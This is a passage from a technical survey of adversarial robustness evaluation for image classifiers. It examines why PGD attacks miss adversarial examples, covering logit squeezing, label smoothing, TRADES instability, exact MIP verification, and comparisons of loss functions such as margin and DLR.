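$$\|z - z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z \cdot z' + \|z'\|^2$$

Only the middle term rewards similarity, while the other two penalise large logits. Summers and Dinneen found that pairing cut the variance of a CIFAR-10 network's logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When they added plain logit squeezing to adversarial training instead of pairing, they got slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing gave.

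### The logit gap divided by the gradient gap

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived a simple estimate of how robust a network is around an input. Like the reasoning behind FGSM, it treats the logits as linear near the input. An attack limited to $\varepsilon$ can then shrink the gap between the true class $y$ and a wrong class $i$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gap's absolute slopes, so the label flips once $\varepsilon$ reaches

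$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_i\|_1}$$

They call the denominator the gradient gap. With several wrong classes, the one with the smallest ratio matters.

Suppose the logit gap of a CIFAR-10 image is 1.0 and its average absolute slope over the 3,072 pixel values is 0.02. The gradient gap is then 61.4. Dividing the logit gap by the gradient gap gives an $\varepsilon_L$ of 0.0163, or about 4/255, so an attack limited to 8/255 should succeed. Training that only rescales the logits leaves this ratio unchanged. If a training method halves the logit gap but cuts the average slope to 0.004, the ratio rises to 0.0407, or about 10/255, and the same attack should fail.

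A network can raise the ratio by enlarging the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning the gradients of different classes so that an attack can't lower the true class's logit without lowering the others too. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both the logit gap and the gradients, but the gradients much more. They attribute the smaller logit gap to the network's lower accuracy on adversarial examples, since a network that is often wrong has a lower cross-entropy loss when it is less certain. On this analysis, low confidence is a side effect of adversarial training, and the robustness comes from the smaller gradients.

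They compared the share of test images for which $\varepsilon_L$ exceeds the attack's limit with the accuracy they measured under attack:

| Network | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logits | Predicted from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 7.05% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.25% | 95.41% | 56.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 13.33% | 10.64% | 0.0% |
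| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 56.22% | 55.57% | 54.97% |

The close match in the last row holds for a one-step attack but not for PGD. The two measured figures are the ones they report elsewhere for a single FGSM step, and 20 steps of PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 45.84% with cross-entropy and 46.90% with a margin loss. The ratio therefore overstates robustness to PGD by 8 or 9 points. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, it understates robustness by nearly 40 points, probably because the logits are far from linear over a distance of 0.3.

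Smoothing can in principle produce real robustness. Goibert and Dohmatob give an example using a two-class linear classifier, where gradient masking is impossible because the gradient is the same everywhere. Each input value $j$ has an average of $+\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, with variance $\mu_j$. The most accurate classifier weights all values equally. The most robust one uses weights proportional to $1 - \varepsilon/\mu_j$, or zero where that is negative. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a value with $\mu_j = 1$ gets a weight of 0.8, one with $\mu_j = 0.25$ gets 0.2, and one with $\mu_j = 0.1$ gets zero because the attack can more than cancel its signal.

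In their experiments, a variant of label smoothing improved accuracy under attack by shifting weight towards the values with the largest signal. The gain came from this change in the direction of the weights, not from lower confidence itself. They also report gains on deep networks under FGSM, a basic iterative attack and two others, but gradient masking could explain those gains.

### The claim to match adversarial training

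Shafahi and colleagues asked whether penalising confidence directly would shrink the gradients as adversarial training does. Label smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap on MNIST, but the logit gap also collapsed, and robustness fell slightly. The result changed when they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. The table gives MNIST accuracy under 40-step PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Label smoothing used a target of 0.82, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

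| Training | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 11.24% | 17.52% |
| Label smoothing only | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 76.81% | 79.55% |
| Logit squeezing only, weight 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing and noise, weight 0.5 | 72.44% | 72.39% |
| Logit squeezing and noise, weight 2 | 79.13% | 78.36% |
| Adversarial training | 93.20% | 93.9% |

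(The network with squeezing alone classified only 64.14% of clean images correctly, so its zero is weak evidence. The one with smoothing alone reached 99.36%.)

They explain that a penalty on clean images controls the network only at those images, and that adding noise to the images extends the penalty's effect to the surrounding space, where adversarial examples lie. If so, the size of the logits on clean images is weak evidence of robustness.

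On CIFAR-10, they claimed to match or beat adversarial training. With strong logit squeezing and noise, a network kept 52.55% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and 48.78% on the margin loss, compared with 45.84% and 46.90% for the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was also higher (92.68% compared with 87.25%).

They then ran stronger attacks on a similar squeezed network. Running PGD on cross-entropy from nine random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. Raising the number of steps on the margin loss from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%, and they acknowledged that under such attacks the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one. They still judged that it wasn't masking its gradients, partly because accuracy fell to zero when they let the attack change the image without limit.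 That check can miss milder masking, as it did with the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

### A longer search on squeezed networks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already tested the methods of Kannan and colleagues with a much more thorough search. They kept cross-entropy as the loss and changed only how PGD searched. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 76.5/255 = 0.3$, they replaced 40 steps of 2.55/255 with 200 steps of 50/255, each about two-thirds of the ball's radius, and then used 10,000 random starts. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 16/255$, they replaced 10 steps of 2/255 with 400 steps of 4/255, and then used 100 random starts. They trained the networks with logit squeezing and clean logit pairing on noisy images.

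| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
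| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Almost all of the apparent robustness from logit squeezing and clean logit pairing disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the default attack had placed logit squeezing 11 points above adversarial training, when it was really 5 points below. Adversarial training's accuracy also fell, but by only 7 points on MNIST.

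By contrast, changing the surrogate loss made almost no difference on a very similar network. The MNIST network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with a squeezing weight of 0.5 had an accuracy of 72.44% under PGD on cross-entropy and 72.39% under PGD on the margin loss. If PGD had been ending at spread-out but correct outputs, the margin loss should have found many of the adversarial examples that cross-entropy missed. On the network that Mosbach and colleagues trained, a better search with the same cross-entropy loss found adversarial examples that the default attack had missed for 65.6% of all test images.

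The two networks come from different research groups, so the comparison depends on how closely they match. Both groups used the small LeNet architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, with a squeezing weight of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 attack steps. The accuracies under the default attack, 72.44% and 70.6%, differ by roughly the sampling error of the second test, which used 1,000 images.

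The training differed more, with Shafahi and colleagues running 400,000 iterations and the other group about 150,000. The formula for the penalty may also differ, in which case a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean quite the same strength in both. Equal totals also don't show that the two losses fooled the same images. Running all the attacks on one network would be cleaner, but these differences are unlikely to account for a contrast between 0.05 points and 65.6.

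Mosbach and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran PGD from 10,000 starts around a single MNIST image, on a network trained with clean logit pairing, and plotted a histogram of the losses it reached. For some images, the attack raised the loss successfully only from a good starting point. On each histogram they marked a loss of 2.30, the top of the ambiguous band for ten classes. If even one run for an image ends above that line, low confidence can't explain why other runs failed. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, found very similar losses from 100,000 starts on their own networks.

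Attacks that don't use gradients further support the rugged-surface account of these networks, with one complication. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a random-search attack of the same name and tested it on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had released. A single run lowered the squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 2.6%, below what PGD reached with 10,000 starts, and the squeezed CIFAR-10 network's to 7.2%. But the attack that estimates slopes from finite differences, which Uesato and colleagues had used to break other defences, left the MNIST network at 54.1%. Replacing the exact gradient with an estimate may not help if the estimate is still local. Square Attack changes whole patches of the image at once, so small bumps in the loss surface affect it less.

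### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing trains on adversarial examples as well as penalising logits, so it is a separate case. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under attack to 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier method and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training. Their attacks aimed for a chosen wrong class, with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and at most 10 steps.

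Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the networks released with the method's code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 already did much more damage. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen class on 98.6% of images and left only 0.6% correctly classified. Their plots show that pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image, and PGD took more steps to converge than on an ordinary network. (Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other networks, which had not been released.)

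The attack succeeded when given extra steps, so the search had caused the earlier failure. The loss surface may not be rugged in every case. An attack can also fail because it has too few steps to cross a region of low loss around the image, even if the gradient points the right way throughout.

On smaller datasets, adversarial logit pairing works better. Mosbach and colleagues measured 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, 3.4 points more than the best network with adversarial training alone, though they couldn't tell whether the gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface. Summers and Dinneen found that pairing beat adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD, but by only 0.7 under the finite-difference attack. Their own combination of pairing, smoothing and mixed training images was ahead by 5.9 and 2.5 points respectively. So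 penalising logits on top of adversarial training may help a little, but PGD exaggerates the gain.

### Label smoothing and the choice of loss

Label smoothing also produces large gains in robustness that a longer attack removes. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing, without noise or adversarial examples, and attacked it with PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. Its accuracy was 41.7% after 10 steps, 34.4% after 20 and 7.2% after 1,000. The finite-difference attack reduced its accuracy to 8.9%. An adversarially trained network stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% throughout.

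Two of their other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low confidence alone stops the attack. Smoothing with a target of 0.99, which trains the model to be very confident, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. On CIFAR-100, where the hundred classes leave far more room for spread-out outputs, smoothing hardly helped, and 10 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 0.9%. They describe the mechanism by which smoothing hinders the search as elusive.

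With very strong smoothing, a network's measured accuracy often depended on which loss the attack used. Shafahi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and a target of only 0.145 for the correct class, barely above the 0.095 for each wrong class. One such network scored 53.93% under PGD on cross-entropy and 40.68% under PGD on the margin loss, and another scored 46.82% and 19.27%. With milder smoothing, the two results were usually within 2 points of each other.

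That pattern fits the low-confidence explanation, since at nearly equal probabilities cross-entropy pushes several logits up together, while the margin loss concentrates on the closest competing class. This explanation is inferred from the accuracies, because the experiment did not record where the failed attacks ended. The same contrast also doesn't appear on MNIST.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for the low-confidence account. It tested Feature Scattering, an adversarial training method that uses a single attack step and smoothed labels. On CIFAR-100, the trained network kept 44.8% accuracy when the self-adjusting version of PGD maximised cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 3.0% when the attack used the same number of steps to maximise DLR, a margin loss divided by the spread of the top logits.

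The search was evidently good enough once it had a suitable loss. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, left accuracy at 24.7%, so the gradient of DLR was a better guide than random search, which would be surprising on a very rugged surface. Rounding is an unlikely cause because the smoothed labels set a target confidence of only one-half. On CIFAR-10, the same change of loss lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.9%. The effect was larger with more classes, as the low-confidence account predicts, because cross-entropy can then rise further without a change of label. Naseer and colleagues attribute the failures to local optima that trap the attack, and these results alone can't rule out that the surface is harder to climb under cross-entropy than under DLR.

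### Mask-AT, a network trained to mislead PGD

To isolate the effect of smoothing, Naseer and colleagues designed a training method, Mask-AT, that deliberately produces masking. It works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to each training image, up to several times the attack's limit.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image and clip the result back to within 8/255 of the original.
3. Train the network to give the resulting image a smoothed label.

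A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, with ordinary labels and noise of up to six times the limit, had 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Lowering the target for the true class, with the rest of the training unchanged, raised this accuracy progressively, to about 75% at a target of 0.25. Replacing the single FGSM step with ten attack steps removed most of the masking.

They also built an attack that takes guidance from a second network without masking. It rescales the defended network's logits using the second network's and pushes its output towards the wrong answers that the second network gives. The table shows accuracy for larger Mask-AT networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

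| Dataset | PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | PGD on margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| SVHN | 52.6% | 46.6% | 34.4% |

The margin loss accounts for less than half of the drop on every dataset. Spread-out outputs could explain that part. The guided attack changes both the loss and the information available to the search, so it can't show what caused the rest.

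They argue that smoothed labels weaken the gradients used in training, so the network learns a loss surface that is smooth near the training images and hides adversarial examples. Their argument wrongly assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is always smaller with a smoothed label. If the network gives the true class a probability of 1, the derivative for that class's logit is zero with an ordinary label and 0.75 in size with a target of 0.25. In an attack that uses ordinary labels, an unconfident output also gives more weight to the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels than a confident output does. If the gradient of the loss over the pixels is weak, the cause must therefore be the gradients of the logits.

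Smoothing doesn't always mask gradients. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a target of 0.5 on adversarial examples from multi-step PGD had 46.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack. Masking arises when smoothing is combined with a weak attack in training. A single step from a distant random point often produces a poor adversarial example, so the network can reach a low training loss without becoming robust.

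### TRADES and its occasional failures

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training whose loss resembles adversarial logit pairing. It minimises

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the output changes under attack. Training therefore uses an attack designed to change the output rather than to produce a wrong label directly.

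Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Some runs were normal, while others looked more robust under PGD and were in fact much less so under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that includes Square Attack:

| Attack | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
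| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

They called a run unstable if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 256 images, instability occurred in none of 6 runs on CIFAR-10, 7 of 10 on CIFAR-100 and all 3 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more frequent.

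The attacks on the unstable run are evidence against the low-confidence account, although the effect of the number of classes might seem to support it. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, less than on the normal run. Improving the search while keeping cross-entropy lowered it by 9.5 points, and the attack without gradients lowered it much further. Li and colleagues also found a highly rugged loss surface in the unstable case. Having more classes can evidently make masking more common even if spread-out outputs don't cause it.

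The failures became rarer as the weight of the pairing penalty increased, so a stronger penalty doesn't explain them either. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256, all 10 runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at $\beta = 6$. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the attack used in training. At the onset of instability, training accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so the perturbations were helping the network classify them. When they replaced that attack with ordinary PGD, which tries to move the prediction away from the true label, the overestimate almost disappeared, but clean accuracy was about 3 points lower than in normal runs.

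Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the images in ten batches whenever a measure of the attack's convergence indicated instability. The repaired runs averaged 24.50% accuracy under PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as normal runs. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, a method for finding weights where the loss is flat. All 10 runs with this method and $\beta = 3$ were unstable, so flattening the loss surface over the weights had not removed its ruggedness over the inputs.

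## Inputs that an attack misses although an adversarial example exists

When a stronger attack lowers a network's robust accuracy, the weaker attack must have missed some adversarial examples, but the drop doesn't show how many both attacks missed. On small networks, a solver can search the whole perturbation ball around each image to determine whether it contains an adversarial example. Researchers can then compare the solver's results with PGD's.

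### Exact verification

In a network with ReLU activations, each unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input through unchanged (on). If the on–off pattern is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the image, and finding the smallest logit gap is easy. The full problem is hard because the number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ everywhere in the ball, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The unit gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and its output $y$ must satisfy

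$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a)$$

If $a$ is 0, the first and third conditions force $y$ to be 0. If $a$ is 1, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $x$. All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle the whole network. Given enough time, it either finds a misclassified point in the ball or proves that none exists. It can also find the nearest adversarial example, whose distance from the image is the image's smallest adversarial distortion.

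The solver can skip most patterns because a small change to the image can't switch most units. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of 121 could switch within a ball of radius 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 such units, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver left 3% of that network's images undecided.

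Anyone can check an adversarial example found by a solver by running the network on it. A proof that none exists is harder to check, and it may not hold for the network as deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks altered to behave differently at different numerical precisions. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and leading verifiers did not account for all such differences. This problem matters little for adversarial examples that an attack missed, because the evidence for each one is an image that the network misclassifies.

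### More misses near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues determined whether an adversarial example exists for every test image on four MNIST networks with the same architecture. Each network was trained for a different $\varepsilon$ by a method that lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes images that the network misclassified before any attack.

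| $\varepsilon$ | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The gap in error is small at first, but even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD missed about one vulnerable image in nine.

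They then grouped the vulnerable images by smallest adversarial distortion and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this smallest distortion was small. On all four networks, its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached $\varepsilon$, where the nearest adversarial example lies at the edge of the ball.

They had expected a decline, because a distant boundary usually leaves less of the ball misclassified. But the low-confidence account also predicts one, because if the label only just flips at the edge of the ball, the loss there may still be inside the ambiguous band. Distance isn't the only influence, since at the same small distortion PGD did worse on networks trained for a larger $\varepsilon$, even though the boundary was then closer to the image relative to the size of the ball.

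### Basins of attraction and restarts

Tjeng and colleagues explain the decline in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD ends at it. If PGD starts at a uniformly random point, its chance of success equals the share $q$ of the ball that belongs to the basin of any adversarial example. With $n$ independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

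$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If the share is 1%, an attack succeeds about 10% of the time with ten starts and 63% of the time with 100. It needs about 300 starts to reach 95%.

The same formula shows that a failed attack can rule out little. If $q$ were 26%, ten starts would all fail only 5% of the time, so ten failures are reasonable evidence that $q$ is below about 26%. Twenty failures lower this limit to 14%, and 1,000 lower it to 0.3%.

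Robust accuracy can also level off long before an attack has succeeded on every vulnerable image. Suppose $q$ is 50% for half of the vulnerable images and 0.1% for the other half. One start finds adversarial examples for 25% of all the vulnerable images, ten starts for 50%, and 100 starts for only 55%. An evaluator who saw the curve flatten after ten starts might conclude that the search was complete, even though nearly half of the vulnerable images were still counted as robust.

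A basin depends on both the attack and the network, since changing the step size, the number of steps or the surrogate loss changes where each run ends. In the one-layer network that Xia and colleagues constructed, $q$ is zero under cross-entropy, so restarts can't help. Success after many restarts doesn't rule out the low-confidence account, because an adversarial example might be at a local maximum where the loss is lower than at a spread-out, correct output elsewhere, and a lucky start could still find it.

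### A handwritten eight

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network using guaranteed limits on its logits over the whole ball. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts did not change the network's label for a test image of an "eight". An exact solver then found a point in the same ball that the network classified as a "two".

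They plotted the loss on the plane containing the clean image, the worst point PGD had found and the solver's adversarial example, and named two causes. First, the adversarial example lay in a corner of the ball, as seen in that plane. Unless PGD's steps become small enough, projection can make the attack bounce between the edges without ever reaching the corner. Second, over a large part of the ball, the gradient pushed the attack towards a side that did not contain the adversarial example.

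The direction of the gradient is probably the more basic cause. If every pixel's gradient kept the same sign near the corner, the steps would move each pixel to its limit and clipping would keep it there. Bouncing therefore suggests the gradient changes direction on the way. Smaller steps would help the attack handle those changes, but they can't help an attack that is following the gradient towards the wrong side of the ball.

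This is evidence that the loss surface directed the attack the wrong way, but over long distances rather than the short ones that define a rugged surface. Low confidence remains a possible cause because Gowal and colleagues did not report the class probabilities at PGD's final point. Ten restarts could also miss a basin that fills up to about a quarter of the ball, so a few dozen more might have found the "two".

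Such images were rare at this radius. On a larger network trained by the same method, the error was 2.11% under PGD and at most 2.23% according to the solver, so PGD missed no more than 12 of 10,000 test images. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the difference on another of their networks was up to 4.5 percentage points. (Both limits count images on which the solver ran out of time as vulnerable.)

### Four CIFAR-10 images

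Exact solvers are too slow for the large networks that do best on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack can still prove that particular images are vulnerable. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a network with extra unlabelled images and attacked it at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts left its accuracy at 61.10%. A multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, lowered it to 56.30%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for nearly 5% of the test images.

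Low confidence can't explain these misses, because both attacks used margin losses, and a perfect search on such a loss always finds an adversarial example if one exists.

A shortage of restarts is an unlikely explanation too. Uesato and colleagues found that 1,000 restarts of 100 steps worked slightly less well than 20 restarts of 200 steps. Most of the missed images must therefore have survived 1,000 starts, which suggests that less than about 0.3% of each ball led the shorter attack to an adversarial example. (A longer run can have a larger basin, but the 200-step attack missed these images as well.)

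They plotted the loss around four of the missed images and found it rather smooth, which they took as weak evidence against gradient masking. The evidence is also weak because, unlike the plot of the "eight", these plots weren't drawn to include the adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Each covered a plane through the clean image, defined by PGD's worst perturbation and a random direction, so it could look smooth even if the loss surface between the clean image and the missed example was not.

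Their other checks also gave evidence against fine ruggedness. The attack that estimates slopes from finite differences left accuracy at 64.9%, and it rarely reached a smaller logit gap than PGD did. If small ripples had made the exact gradient misleading, estimating the slope over a wider area should have helped more often. The multi-targeted attack relied on gradients, so they were usable once the attack had a specific target class.

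On randomly chosen images, PGD's final losses were tightly clustered across restarts. On two of the plotted images where only the multi-targeted attack had succeeded, the final losses varied between restarts. Uesato and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign of gradient masking. That is right under the broad definition of gradient masking, but a few wide, smooth hills in the loss surface would also produce the variation, and only the highest hill might cross the decision boundary.

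### Is the adversarial region just too small?

When the gradient works normally, the small size of the misclassified part of the ball can't by itself explain why an attack misses it. Suppose a linear model classifies an MNIST image with 784 pixels, each of which has the same influence on the logit gap, and the label flips once the average pixel has moved by half of $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. For a random point in the ball, the average movement has a standard deviation of about $0.02\varepsilon$. The boundary is therefore 24 standard deviations away, so the adversarial region is a negligible share of the ball and random sampling would never find it. Yet PGD reaches it from every starting point because the gradient is the same everywhere, which means the region's basin is the whole ball.

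A small adversarial region can therefore explain a miss only if the gradient leads elsewhere from most starting points, so it is a special case of the loss-surface explanation. This can happen even if the surface is neither rugged nor flat. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the margin loss rises on both sides of the input, the gradient leads to the wrong edge from half the starting points in the ball. If it did so from 99% of them, PGD would almost always fail, even though the surface would be just as smooth.

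In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such regions to test verification software. They trained 26 small networks on random synthetic inputs with 10 to 75 values each. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted an adversarial example near each one, changing every value by at least 98% of $\varepsilon$, so the planted point lies close to a corner of the ball. One part of the loss trained the network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin, and the other part, adversarial training, removed any adversarial examples that PGD could find.

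The networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Of these, 206 were found by neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Low confidence can't be the reason, because the networks have only two classes.

On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points were from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was 0.00026 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.00073 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, or 0.05% and 0.37% of the ball's radius. They conclude that the points are hard to find because they are so close to the decision boundary. The linear example suggests that adversarial training mattered at least as much, because it made the network resistant to PGD in the surrounding space. Zhou and colleagues also found that planted points with a larger misclassification margin tended to be easier for attacks to find.

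Tjeng and colleagues had already described a similar possibility, that training could make a network appear robust by producing as many adversarial examples as possible at distances close to $\varepsilon$. The planted points prove that a network can contain adversarial examples that a very long search misses, but not that ordinary training produces such networks. The points also exposed faults in the verifiers. A 2023 version of Marabou reported 19 of 20 vulnerable inputs as safe on two transformer networks, so a claimed proof of safety can be wrong if the software that produced it is faulty.

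Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a search for adversarial examples that nobody planted in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. It searches over on–off patterns of the network's ReLU units instead of over pixels. The method fixes some units as on or off and computes a lower bound on the logit gap for the part of the perturbation ball where the units have those states. It discards any part where the bound is positive, since no adversarial example can be there. It concentrates on the parts with the most negative bounds and passes the smaller problems that remain to a solver. A parallel search starts from the near misses of attacks that need less computation and lets some of their units switch.

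*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* tested its search on images that no verifier could prove safe. According to Zhang's slides, those images had also survived AutoAttack and 500 restarts of 1,000-step PGD. The search found adversarial examples for some of them, about ten times faster than a general-purpose solver. Because the images were chosen for having resisted other methods, the results don't show how common such misses are. Even on small networks, it is still unknown whether some images are safe, because the strongest attacks find no adversarial example and the best verifiers can't prove that none exists.

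## Changing the attack's loss or changing its search

When an exact solver is too slow, evaluators usually diagnose a failed attack by changing one part of it and running it again. Each explanation attributes the failure to a different part of the attack, so the explanations predict different results.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose PGD on cross-entropy fails on an input.

| What stopped the attack | Change that should make it succeed | What the result leaves undecided |
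|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence outputs | A loss that aims at one wrong class, with the same steps | Whether cross-entropy was highest at a correct output or was only hard to climb |
| A rugged surface | Larger steps, restarts, averaged gradients, gradient-free search or examples transferred from another network, with the same loss | Whether the search climbed higher or came across an adversarial example by chance |
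| A vanishing gradient | Rescaling the logits | Whether the gradient was too small or was pulling towards several classes at once |
| No adversarial example exists | None | Whether every attack missed one |

Two earlier cases each match a single row well, but most cases are harder to match to just one. On the k-winners-take-all network, averaging the gradient was enough for the attack to succeed. On logit-squeezed MNIST networks, a longer search worked, while a margin loss hardly helped.

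### The margin loss and the DLR loss

The margin loss, also called the Carlini–Wagner loss, is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Ties aside, the margin loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, so if PGD also misses an adversarial example when using this loss, the failure comes from the search.

The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

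$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change DLR, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in the ratio. While the label is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. For a given gap between the top two logits, DLR is higher when the third-largest logit is much smaller, so it steers the attack away from outputs where several wrong classes have similar logits. DLR requires at least three classes.

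Croce and Hein compared losses and searches on 43 networks. The table gives average robust accuracy for APGD (their self-adjusting version of PGD) and for the fixed-step version that most often did best.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of $\varepsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, and changing the search lowered it by 1 to 2. However, the comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for the loss, because both searches follow local gradients and differ much less than, say, PGD and Square Attack. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

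### One input worked through the table

Xia and colleagues constructed a one-layer network small enough that you can try every change by hand. At the input $(-0.3, 0.05)$, the network's logits are −0.02, −0.25 and −0.045, and the true class is 0. The attack can change each input value by up to 0.2.

| Attack | Where it ends | Label there |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, even with more steps, averaged gradients or random restarts | $(-0.1, -0.15)$ | 0, correct |
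| Margin loss | $(-0.1, 0.25)$ | 2, wrong |
| DLR | $(-0.1, 0.25)$ | 2, wrong |
| Cross-entropy, logits multiplied by 10 | $(-0.1, 0.25)$ | 2, wrong |

The margin loss and DLR succeed, as the low-confidence account predicts. Rescaling also succeeds, even though the gradient had not vanished. Raising the second input value increases the score of class 2 and lowers that of class 1, and it raises cross-entropy only if class 2 is more than four times as probable as class 1. At the clean input, multiplying by 10 increases this ratio from 1.2 to 7.8, so cross-entropy then rises with the second input value.

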